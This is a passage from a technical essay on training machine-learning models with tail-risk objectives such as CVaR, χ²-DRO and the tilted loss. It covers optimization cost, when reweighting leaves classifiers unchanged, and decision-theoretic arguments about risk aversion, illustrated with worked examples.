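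Levy and colleagues compare how many gradient evaluations different methods need, in the worst case, to come within ε of the lowest CVaR when the losses are convex. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ERM needs 1/ε² evaluations to come within ε of the lowest average loss. Joint updates of η need 1/(α²ε²) to do the same for CVaR, which is 10,000 times as many at α = 1%. Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces this factor to 1/α, or 100, and they prove that no method working from random samples can do better in general. Multilevel Monte Carlo starts from a small batch and adds a correction from a batch of random size, with each doubling in size half as likely. The correction measures the difference between the CVaR gradient of the whole batch and the average of the CVaR gradients of its two halves. In practice the method was too noisy, and ordinary minibatches with a well-chosen batch size and step size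 did better. Training on the full dataset took 9 to 36 times as many gradient evaluations as their sampling methods.

Many fast optimizers require a smooth function, but F has a kink where a loss crosses η. One way to smooth F is to subtract a penalty for uneven weights, multiplied by a smoothing parameter ν, from the adversary's total. A case's weight then rises gradually from zero to the cap as its loss increases, instead of jumping. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rounding off the corner of max(L − η, 0) in the threshold formula.

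The amount of smoothing matters. On a credit dataset at α = 1%, Laguel and colleagues found that their optimizer failed when the smoothing parameter ν was below 0.001 and gave essentially the ERM solution when ν was above 1,000. Values in between worked. Smoothing can't by itself make up for the scarcity of tail cases, because it doesn't put more of them into a batch.

Adaptive sampling does, by drawing difficult examples more often. Curi and colleagues treat training as a game between a learner, which adjusts the model, and a sampler, which plays the adversary from the reweighting view. The sampler keeps a score for each of the N training examples, and all scores start equal. In each round it draws an example i with a probability qᵢ based on the scores, and the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, without the factor of 1/α. The sampler then multiplies the example's score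 by

exp(s × Lᵢ/qᵢ)

where s is a step size. Dividing by qᵢ compensates for examples that the sampler seldom draws. To respect the cap on weights, the method turns the scores into a probability distribution over sets of k = αN examples (rounded down), known as a determinantal point process. An example's chance of being in the set is at most 1, so dividing that chance by k gives a sampling probability of at most 1/k. Training starts out as ERM and gradually concentrates on the tail.

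After T rounds on N training examples, the expected CVaR on the training set exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times √(N log N / T), plus the learner's optimization error. The number of rounds must therefore be well above the number of examples. The proof assumes that the learner can nearly minimize any weighted average loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

Curi and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with ERM, with direct minimization of F on random batches, and with a smoothed version of F. On the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling matched ERM's accuracy and achieved a lower CVaR. In one comparison of training speed, adaptive sampling took 7 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 85% training accuracy, while ERM took 9 and the smoothed version took 21. Direct minimization never exceeded 70%. It needed much smaller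 learning rates because its large gradients caused numerical overflow.

Direct minimization sometimes reached the lowest CVaR, both on CIFAR-10 and on the simpler classification tasks, but the resulting models were nearly useless because their predicted probabilities were close to uniform. A two-class example shows how this can happen. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is −log p when the model gives the true class a probability of p. A model that always gives each class 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every case, and so a CVaR of 0.69 at any α. A model that gives the true class 99% in 98% of cases, and 1% in the rest, has an average loss of only 0.10, but its CVaR at α = 1% is 4.6. Adaptive sampling avoided such uninformative models in these experiments, although they would have a lower CVaR here.

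Recent methods combine several remedies. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) trains neural networks to decide when to exercise a financial option. It uses a soft penalty and a threshold estimated from each batch. It also starts with a mild tail level and tightens it during training, although its convergence guarantee covers only a fixed level. CVaR here measures the worst rewards, so higher is better. The method had the highest average CVaR across 24 versions of the problem and the shortest recorded training time, but the timings came from different sessions, some on shared hardware.

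*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) goes further into the tail, to α = 0.1%. It replaces the usual CVaR estimate with one from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations. Over four training runs with each objective, the one based on extreme value theory made early training steadier, but both reached a similar CVaR on validation data after about 20 epochs.

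### How the relatives weight a large loss

CVaR gives every loss beyond the threshold the same weight, which Holland and Haress consider too restrictive. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, describe many alternatives. Several of them are optimized certainty equivalents, which generalize the threshold formula to

minimum over η of η + E[φ(L − η)]

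where φ is a convex penalty that never decreases. In training, the weight of a case relative to ERM is the slope of φ at L − η, so the shape of φ determines how fast the weight grows:

- For the average, φ(x) = x. The slope is always 1.
- For CVaR, φ(x) = max(x, 0)/α. The slope is 0 below the threshold and 1/α above it.
- For χ²-DRO with a penalty λ, φ(x) = x + x²/(2λ) down to x = −λ, and is constant below that. The slope grows in a straight line. In the reweighting view, the adversary has no cap on any single weight, but pays λ/2 times the average of (nqᵢ − 1)². If no weight falls to zero, the objective equals the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ.
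- For the exponentially tilted loss, φ(x) = (exp(tx) − 1)/t with t above zero. The objective simplifies to (1/t) × log E[exp(tL)], and the weights grow in proportion to exp(tL).

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the losses, with weights that depend on rank and never decrease from the smallest loss to the largest. Any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions α, where the CVaR at α = 1 is the ordinary average. At the other extreme, the maximum loss puts all the weight on the largest loss, and CVaR approaches it as α goes to zero.

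The next table applies these objectives to the ten losses. The last column gives the weight the worst case would have if its loss were 40 instead of 20.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the loss of 5 | Weight on the loss of 20 | Weight if 20 became 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half average, half CVaR (spectral) | 7.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
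| χ²-DRO, λ = 10 | 4.71 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Tilted loss, t = 0.1 | 5.64 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Maximum loss | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only χ²-DRO and the tilted loss give the worst case more weight when its loss doubles. CVaR caps the weight at 1/(αn), and a spectral measure fixes it by rank. A catastrophe's cost still counts when the weight is capped, because the loss already includes the cost weight. Doubling the cost therefore doubles that case's gradient, and CVaR rises from 12.5 to 22.5. With χ²-DRO or tilting, the extra weight is added on top of the higher cost. The two kinds of weighting can be combined by smoothing CVaR with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the weights are from uniform. The weights then grow exponentially with the loss until they reach the cap.

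Mixing CVaR with the average makes frequent minor errors count again. Under the half-and-half mixture at α = 1%, System B scores 0.58, while a version of B with a minor error on every case would score 1. CVaR alone gives both the same score. System A scores 5.57 under the mixture and still ranks last.

Other spectral measures can be harder to train, because a case's weight depends on its rank in the whole distribution, which the developer has to estimate. Holland and Haress guarantee an error of at most ε with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁸, compared with 1/ε² for CVaR, though they suggest ways to improve this. Levy and colleagues prove that if χ²-DRO sets a fixed limit on the spread of the weights, instead of penalizing it, the variance of the batch gradient may not shrink however large the batch is.

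Objectives whose weights keep growing with the loss are also finite for fewer loss distributions. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is. χ²-DRO requires a finite variance as well, so it is infinite for a Pareto loss with a tail index of 1.5, for which CVaR is finite. The tilted loss is infinite for every Pareto loss, whatever its tail index, because exp(tL) grows faster than any power law shrinks. On such data, its value keeps rising as the sample grows and depends increasingly on the largest loss recorded so far.

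## When a tail objective leaves the classifier unchanged

Training on CVaR can take far more computation than training on the average loss, so a developer needs to know when it changes the result. Using CVaR does not change the result when a classifier is judged only by how many errors it makes, because the classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR.

### Counting errors

Suppose that every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0. Suppose also that the classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. If it is wrong on a fraction e of the n cases, then

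CVaR_α = min(1, e/α)

The reweighting view gives a short proof. The classifier makes en errors. If e is at most α, giving each error the largest permitted weight, 1/(αn), produces an average loss of e/α. If e is larger than α, all the weight can go on the errors, and the average loss is 1.

This value never falls as e rises, so minimizing the error rate also minimizes CVaR. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) and added that the two objectives have the same minimizers if the lowest achievable error rate is below α. Otherwise every candidate has a CVaR of 1, so the tail objective can't rank them. For example, classifiers with error rates of 3% and 6% have CVaRs of 0.3 and 0.6 at α = 10%, but both have a CVaR of 1 at α = 1%.

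Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for DRO with f-divergences, which measure how far the adversary's weights are from the original ones. Since all errors have the same loss, the worst average depends only on how many there are. If the adversary may choose any weights for which the average of (nqᵢ − 1)² is at most 1, the worst average loss for an error rate e of up to 50% is e + √(e(1 − e)). This is 0.27 at an error rate of 5% and 0.40 at 10%. As Hu and colleagues point out, a developer who picks the regularization strength with the lowest worst-case error rate gets the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

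The equivalence still holds if every error has the same cost c, because this only multiplies every CVaR by c. It fails when costs differ. System A makes fewer errors than System B, but B has the lower CVaR at α = 1% because a few of A's errors are catastrophic. A tail objective that can reweight any case therefore needs a loss that depends on how bad each error is.

The equivalence also fails when the adversary can only reweight whole groups of cases. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 5%. One spreads its errors evenly over all groups, while the other makes them all in a group containing 10% of the cases. Their worst-group error rates are 5% and 50%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst of several known groups, can therefore distinguish them even when the loss only counts errors.

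### Training with a surrogate loss

Error counts have no useful gradient, so developers train classifiers on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. These losses vary continuously, so minimizing their CVaR generally gives a different model from ERM.

Hu and colleagues describe the difference for models with a single numerical output. Any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The slope of this steeper loss is the slope of the original loss multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the original loss increases.

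A steeper loss can lower the worst surrogate losses while increasing the number of errors. Suppose that two classifiers each choose between two classes on 100 cases:

| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true class | 99% in 98 cases, 1% in 2 cases | 60% in 90 cases, 40% in 10 cases |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |
| CVaR of cross-entropy, α = 5% | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| CVaR of errors, α = 5% | 0.4 | 1 |

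Minimizing the CVaR of cross-entropy selects D, which makes five times as many errors and has the higher CVaR when errors are counted.

Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, even DRO training on common surrogate losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the original training distribution. They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the classifier robust. This conclusion assumes that only the number of errors matters. They accept that DRO may produce robust models in regression, where the training loss is often the loss that matters in use.

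### Randomized classifiers

A randomized classifier picks one of several models at random for each prediction. Its loss on a case is its probability of error, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the formula min(1, e/α) no longer applies.

Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models. Each has an accuracy of 90%, and no two are wrong on the same case, so on half of all cases, one of the five is wrong. A classifier that picks a model at random has an error probability of 0.2 on those cases. Its CVaR at α = 10% is therefore 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model, and its average accuracy is still 90%. They also prove that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error rate.

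However, this improvement depends on averaging each case's loss over the random picks before selecting the worst cases. After the picks, 10% of cases still have errors, and the CVaR of the actual losses is 1 again. Randomizing spreads the risk over more cases but does not reduce the expected number of errors. That may be fairer to a loan applicant whom a fixed model would always wrongly reject, but if the errors are fatal, the expected number of deaths is the same. In this example, a majority vote of the five models would be better because it would always be right.

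To build a randomized classifier from data, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains a series of models on reweighted versions of the same dataset:

1. Train a model with equal weights on all examples, and record its errors.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to exp(ηk), where k is the number of models so far that got it wrong and η is a step size. Train the next model with these weights.
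3. Repeat until there are T models.
4. Use a linear program to find the probabilities of picking each model that minimize CVaR on a validation set.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on criminal records from COMPAS, celebrity photographs from CelebA, and the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained 100 models each for COMPAS and CIFAR-10 and 50 each for CelebA and CIFAR-100, and ran every experiment five times. On all four datasets, the randomized classifier had a much lower CVaR than ERM at small α and about the same CVaR at large α. It achieved the lower CVaR by reducing accuracy on majority-group examples. They plot the CVaRs as curves without giving the numbers, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods.

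With 30 models, training took three to six times as long as ERM, and adding more models improved results only slowly. For 50,000 examples, the theoretical guarantee requires at least 500 models to ensure a training CVaR within 0.1 of the error rate that each model achieves on its own weighted data. With 30 models, the same bound allows a gap of 0.42.

Users can also exploit the randomness. Zhai and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps applying for a credit card until the classifier approves the application. If one of five equally likely models would approve it, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of success.

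### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks have a different problem, which affects cost weights as well as tail objectives. A network with many more parameters than training examples can often fit every example, so the average, the CVaR and every weighted average of its training losses all approach zero. Many models fit the data equally well, and which one results depends on the training procedure.

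*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes methods that minimize a weighted average of the losses and may change the weights at every step. These include fixed cost weights, Group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change is also a weighted sum of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change fits all the labels. Gradient training that reaches zero loss from the same starting point therefore ends at the same model, however it weights the examples.

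Zhai and colleagues showed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, weighting by class frequency and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They then extended the theorem to very wide neural networks with squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted network's output and the ERM network's output shrinks to zero on every test input of bounded size.

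For classification with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, so the theorem is about their direction. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the output for a case lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large m, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by a weight q gives

q × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log q))

A weight of 1,000 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 6.9. Training keeps increasing all the margins, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. In a linear model, the direction of the parameters approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible and does not depend on the weights. So after long enough training, multiplying the loss on a potential catastrophe by 1,000 may leave the classifier unchanged.

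Zhai and colleagues could not extend the unregularized classification theorem to neural networks with their method. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) has a similar result for networks whose output quadruples when every parameter doubles. These networks learn which treatment to give from training examples weighted by patients' outcomes. Positive weights change the course of training but not the max-margin problem that the network ends up solving.

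CVaR does not always meet the conditions of these theorems. The theorems for classification and for wide networks without regularization require every example's weight to stay above zero, but CVaR gives zero weight to all cases outside the current tail. The argument for linear models with squared loss has no such condition, so it covers CVaR if training brings all the losses to zero. Mixing CVaR with the average keeps every weight above zero.

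The theorems also assume very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks, which may behave differently from ordinary networks. They do not cover a model that never fits all its training data, because its remaining losses still depend on the weights.

### What keeps the weights effective

Regularization can preserve the effect of the weights by penalizing large changes to the parameters, but only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data. In regression with wide networks, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularized network's training loss is below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most a constant times √ε. In the six-image test, all three methods still reached the same parameters under weak regularization but reached different ones under strong regularization.

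*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) lists early stopping and adding or removing training examples as two other ways to get a different model. Changing the loss can also work. If the loss falls like 1/m^k, where m is the margin, instead of exponentially, a weight q has the same effect as dividing the margin by q^(1/k), and this effect does not fade as margins grow.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, showed how much model size matters in practice. They trained image classifiers on data with misleading patterns and weighted the groups so that each counted equally. In CelebA, the classifiers had to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, they had to tell water birds from land birds, and most birds appeared against their usual background.

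| | Smaller model that does not fit all examples | Larger models that fit all examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group test error | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group test error | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had lower average error, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them. Without the weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

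Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to how many examples a model has to memorize. A classifier that relies on the background has to memorize only the few birds in unusual places, while one that relies on the bird itself has to memorize every bird that is hard to recognize, which may be more. Training favors the solution that requires less memorization, even though it fails on new birds in unusual places. In simulations where the groups were the same size, bigger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

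Discarding examples from the larger groups worked better than weighting. A large model trained on 3.4% of the CelebA training data, balanced across groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best weighted model, a small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Discarding examples this way requires group labels, and a developer with only a few known catastrophes would have to discard nearly all the other data.

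Weights can help if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under ERM, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class frequency, it had learned all four by step 70.

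In their simplified mathematical model, both methods end at the same solution, but ERM takes about √R times as long to learn the distinctions between rare classes, where R is the ratio of class sizes. If R is 10,000, it takes about 100 times as long. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their frequency removes the delay. These results describe how quickly a network learns its training data, and early stopping does not always improve results on new data. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ERM, even with early stopping.

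Weights also remain effective when a developer retrains only the last layer of a large network, which has few enough parameters that it often can't fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class in this situation. Let p be the share of examples in the rare class and r the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of examples. For normally distributed data and squared loss, the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

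(1 − p)/p + [(1 − p)/p − 1] × r/(2p − r)

The first term, the ratio of the class sizes, is the usual weight. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.2, this ratio is 4, but the full formula gives 7. On CelebA photographs, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that the best weight was larger with fewer examples for each input to the last layer. In their theoretical setting, the best weights gave lower errors than discarding examples from the common class. Sagawa and colleagues found the reverse for networks that fit every training example.

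The formula applies only if r is less than 2p. Above that limit, the rare class has the higher error rate whatever its weight. If the rare class makes up 1% of the data, the training set therefore needs more than 50 examples for each input to the last layer. For a class as rare as System A's catastrophes, one case in 10,000, it needs more than 5,000 examples per input, or more than 2.5 million for a layer with 500 inputs.

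## Whether risk aversion belongs in the objective once costs are set

Even when a tail objective changes the trained model, the developer needs a reason to want the change. If the cost figures are right, choosing System B over System A means accepting 10,000 extra units of harm per million cases to avoid catastrophes whose harm is already included in A's total.

### The expected-utility argument

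The main argument for keeping the average comes from decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, which are known probability distributions over outcomes. The agent's preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.
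- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance of Z is better than a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of Z. The same holds for any other percentages and any Z.

*Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) explains that an agent whose decisions satisfy certain axioms must act as if it maximizes expected utility. If cost is utility with the sign reversed, this is the same as minimizing expected cost.

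In this argument, assigning a cost of 1 to a minor error and 1,000 to a catastrophe means being indifferent between a certain minor error and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe. A developer who dislikes gambling with catastrophes should already have assigned them a higher cost, so applying CVaR to these costs counts the severity of a catastrophe twice.

The argument is weaker when costs are in dollars or deaths. The axioms allow an agent to treat a loss of $1 million as more than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $1,000, and economists usually assume that people are risk-averse in this sense. Such an agent still minimizes an expected value, but of how bad the loss is rather than of the dollars lost.

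Holland and Tanabe take the loss function as given and argue that convenience and precedent are the only reasons to judge a loss distribution by its mean alone. Their argument seems right for cross-entropy and squared error, which nobody derived from preferences between lotteries. But if a developer did derive the costs from such preferences, the axioms of expected utility are a reason in principle to use the mean.

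### CVaR as a change of costs

The threshold formula, η plus 1/α times the expected excess over η, also shows what CVaR does to the costs. Suppose the parameters w* and the threshold η* together minimize it, and hold η* fixed. If some other parameters gave a lower expected excess over η*, the whole sum would be lower too, which contradicts the assumption. So w* also minimizes

E[max(L(w) − η*, 0)]

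This is an ordinary expected cost with a different cost table. Losses up to η* now count as zero, and larger losses are reduced by η*. At α = 1%, the best choice in the example is B, with a threshold of 1. The next table compares the resulting costs with those of a developer who assigns a higher cost to catastrophes.

| | Stated costs | Costs implied by CVaR, α = 1% | Higher catastrophe cost |
|---|---|---|---|
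| Minor error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1,000 | 999 | 1,200 |
| Expected cost of A | 0.15 | 0.0999 | 0.17 |
| Expected cost of B | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

CVaR selects B because it ignores minor errors. Average cost also selects B once a catastrophe's cost is set above 1,100, and it still counts minor errors. Few people would defend setting the cost of minor errors to zero, but a developer who thinks 1,000 is too low for a catastrophe can raise that figure and defend the new one.

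The implied table is also hard to know in advance, because the threshold η* depends on α and on the available models. At α = 20%, A is the best choice and η* is 0, so CVaR leaves the stated costs unchanged.

### Costs that are too low or unknown

One reply is that developers tend to underestimate the cost of disasters, but they can correct a known bias by raising the cost. If the cost is merely uncertain, they can use its average. For example, a catastrophe that is equally likely to cost 500 or 2,000 has an average cost of 1,250. The expected cost of A is then 0.175, and minimizing average cost selects B.

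The choice is harder when nobody can give the probabilities. In Ellsberg's well-known experiment, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 green balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain that economists model this preference by weakening the independence axiom. The agent considers a set of plausible probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected utility over that set. In their account, DRO corresponds to this cautious agent, while ERM corresponds to one who fully trusts the sample's distribution.

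CVaR is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), so uncertainty about the error distribution gives it some support. But α then has to reflect which distributions the developer considers plausible. At α = 1%, the worst distribution for A has catastrophes in 1% of cases, minor errors in the other 99%, and no correct outputs. A developer who has measured A's minor error rate at about 5% is unlikely to find that plausible. If the developer is instead unsure whether a catastrophe costs 500 or 2,000, using the higher figure gives A an average cost of 0.25 and B 0.16, which favors B while still counting minor errors.

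### Ruin

Another reply is that a low average only helps over many cases, and ruin ends the sequence. But the cost of a catastrophe can include the value of the cases lost. Suppose a catastrophe would shut down a service that could have handled 10,000 more cases, each worth 0.02. This adds 200 to the catastrophe's cost, raising it from 1,000 to 1,200. That is above 1,100, so minimizing average cost selects B.

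A curved utility function can also rule out risking everything. Bernoulli proposed the logarithm of wealth as utility. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so an agent that maximizes expected log wealth rejects any gamble that could leave it with nothing.

Applying CVaR repeatedly has a different effect, because it inflates the chance of failure at every step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) studies a process that pays 1 if it survives a series of steps, with a 5% chance of ending at each step. An agent with α = 10% evaluates the last step by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. Half of these are failures, so the agent values the step as if the chance of failure were 50%, ten times the actual chance. Repeating this calculation backward gives a value of 0.125 three steps before the reward, compared with an expected value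 of 0.86. The higher probability may suit someone who distrusts the 5% estimate, but someone who trusts it would be using a probability they believe is wrong.

### Other axioms

Supporters of CVaR also point out that it has axioms of its own. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. In terms of losses, they are:

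- Monotonicity: if one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed loss raises the risk by the same amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR is coherent, meaning that it is monotone, translation invariant, positively homogeneous and subadditive, while VaR lacks subadditivity. But the plain average also has all four properties, so coherence is no reason to prefer CVaR to the average.

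The axioms were also meant for setting capital requirements. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a financial position as the capital a firm must add to make the position acceptable to a regulator. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes measuring exposure to losses from ranking options by preference. A bank can hold enough capital to satisfy a CVaR rule and still choose its loans by expected profit.

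Föllmer and Weber also question positive homogeneity, which implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up. A firm that could survive a loss of $1 million might not survive one of $100 million.

Yaari's dual theory is a more direct challenge, because it concerns choice. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) compares it with expected utility. In the dual theory, losses keep their stated size and the agent transforms the probabilities instead. For losses of zero or more, the agent minimizes

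∫ g(P(L > t)) dt, from t = 0 upward

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, this is the average. If g(p) is the smaller of p/α and 1, it is CVaR. For A at α = 1%, the integral is 1 between t = 0 and t = 1, because g is 1 there, and 0.01 × 999 between t = 1 and t = 1,000. The total is 10.99, as before.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (2013) combines a utility function, which measures how good or bad each outcome is, with a function g, which expresses how much the agent cares about the worst possibilities. On this view, the two describe different attitudes, so using both doesn't count severity twice. This answer to the double-counting objection is consistent, but it requires giving up the independence axiom.

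### What giving up independence costs

Suppose a developer adds trivial cases that both A and B always get right, until the original cases make up only 5% of the workload. At α = 1%, A's CVaR is now 0.75 and B's is 0.80, so the tail objective switches from B to A, even though neither system has changed and the new cases give no reason to prefer either. A still has the lower average cost, because adding the cases multiplies both expected costs by 0.05.

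A developer could avoid the switch by reducing α to 0.05%, but this requires deciding which cases belong to the workload. Changing g to a function such as g(p) = p^0.9 also avoids the switch. A then scores 0.32 and B scores 0.19, and dilution multiplies both scores by the same factor. Such a function still violates independence for other mixtures.

In a second example, one system makes a catastrophic error in one case out of 100,000 and no other errors, so its CVaR at α = 1% is 1, the same as B's. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which of these two systems handles each case, the combined CVaR is 1.50. Föllmer and Weber report that expectiles are the only coherent measures based solely on the loss distribution that give a mixture of two equally risky lotteries the same risk as either lottery. An expectile is a threshold that balances the average excess above it against the average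 shortfall below it in a chosen ratio. CVaR is an expectile only when α = 100%, where it equals the average.

CVaR is also less cautious about extreme events than its name suggests. Consider three systems with no errors apart from those listed:

| Frequency of errors | Cost of each error | Expected cost | CVaR, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
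| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

CVaR is an average within the tail, so making an error ten times as costly and ten times as rare leaves it unchanged. CVaR at this level therefore doesn't rank the last system as more dangerous than the others. Someone who thinks it is the most dangerous needs a cost that rises more steeply with the size of the disaster, or an objective such as the exponentially tilted loss.

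### Decisions made in sequence

An agent, unlike a classifier, may make many decisions per case, and minimizing CVaR can then lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose a coin toss comes first. Heads brings a loss of 10, and tails brings a choice between a certain loss of 4 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 0 or 5.

At α = 75%, CVaR averages the worst 75% of outcomes, which are all the heads, with a loss of 10, and the worse half of the tails. If the agent plans to take the certain loss of 4 after tails, CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 8. If it plans to gamble on an equal chance of losing 5 or 0, CVaR is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 5)/0.75 = 8.33, so before the toss the agent prefers the certain loss. But after the coin lands tails, the gamble's CVaR is (0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = 3.33, which is less than 4, so the agent now prefers the gamble. An agent minimizing expected loss would prefer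 the gamble both before and after the toss.

*Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) identifies this inconsistency as the main challenge in using CVaR for control. The inconsistency can also be expensive. In a hedging example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021), a static risk measure, which evaluates the whole plan at the start, underestimated the capital needed by 6%.

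Gagne and Dayan describe two consistent alternatives. In the precommitted version, the agent keeps judging its choices by their effect on the original CVaR. After tails, it therefore uses α = 50% instead of 75%, which makes the gamble's CVaR 5, and the agent keeps to its plan. The agent becomes more cautious after good luck. In a simulated walk past a lava pit, the precommitted agent started on a riskier route than the others and kept farther from the pit near the end.

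In the nested version, the agent applies CVaR at every step to the value of the steps that follow. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example with two steps that each cost 0 or 2 with equal probability. At α = 50%, the static CVaR of the total cost is 3, but the nested value is 4. That is the total cost when both steps go badly, which happens only a quarter of the time.

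Nested pessimism grows with the number of steps. In another example from Gagne and Dayan, each stage yields +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. At α = 10%, the nested value of four stages is −4, the total after four losses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. CVaR applied once to the total is +0.88.

### Risk per case and risk in total

The CVaR in the A/B example is calculated from the loss on a single case. A developer or an insurer may care more about the total cost of all cases, and judging the systems by total cost can rank them differently.

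If cases are independent, A's total over n cases has an expected value of 0.15n and a standard deviation of about 10√n. B's expected total is 0.16n, with a standard deviation of only 0.37√n. For large n, both totals are roughly normal, and the worst 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. This gives approximately:

| Independent cases | Expected total, A | Expected total, B | CVaR of total at α = 1%, A | CVaR of total at α = 1%, B |
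|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 150,000 | 160,000 | 177,000 | 161,000 |
| 100 million | 15.0 million | 16.0 million | 15.3 million | 16.0 million |

B has the lower tail risk over a million cases, but A does over 100 million. The switch comes between six and seven million cases, because A's advantage in the average grows in proportion to the number of cases, n, while its extra variability grows only with √n. A developer who applies CVaR to each case separately would choose B every time, and over 100 million cases the total would have a worse CVaR than if they had chosen A.

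Philosophers have made similar long-run arguments against risk aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains that these arguments do not apply to constant absolute risk aversion, which here means minimizing the average of exp(tL) for some positive t. The exponentially tilted loss ranks options the same way. For n independent cases, the tilted loss of the total is n times that of one case, so the ranking does not depend on n. In the A/B example, B has the lower tilted loss for any t above about 0.00019, whether there is one case or 100 million.

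The best defense of case-level CVaR may be fairness. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis gets no benefit from the millions of correct diagnoses given to others. Someone who gives extra weight to the people who fare worst can therefore reject the long-run argument, since the total doesn't show how the harm is distributed. But this is a moral view, and anyone who uses it to defend CVaR has to explain why a minor harm to everyone outside the tail should count for nothing.

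### Failures that happen together

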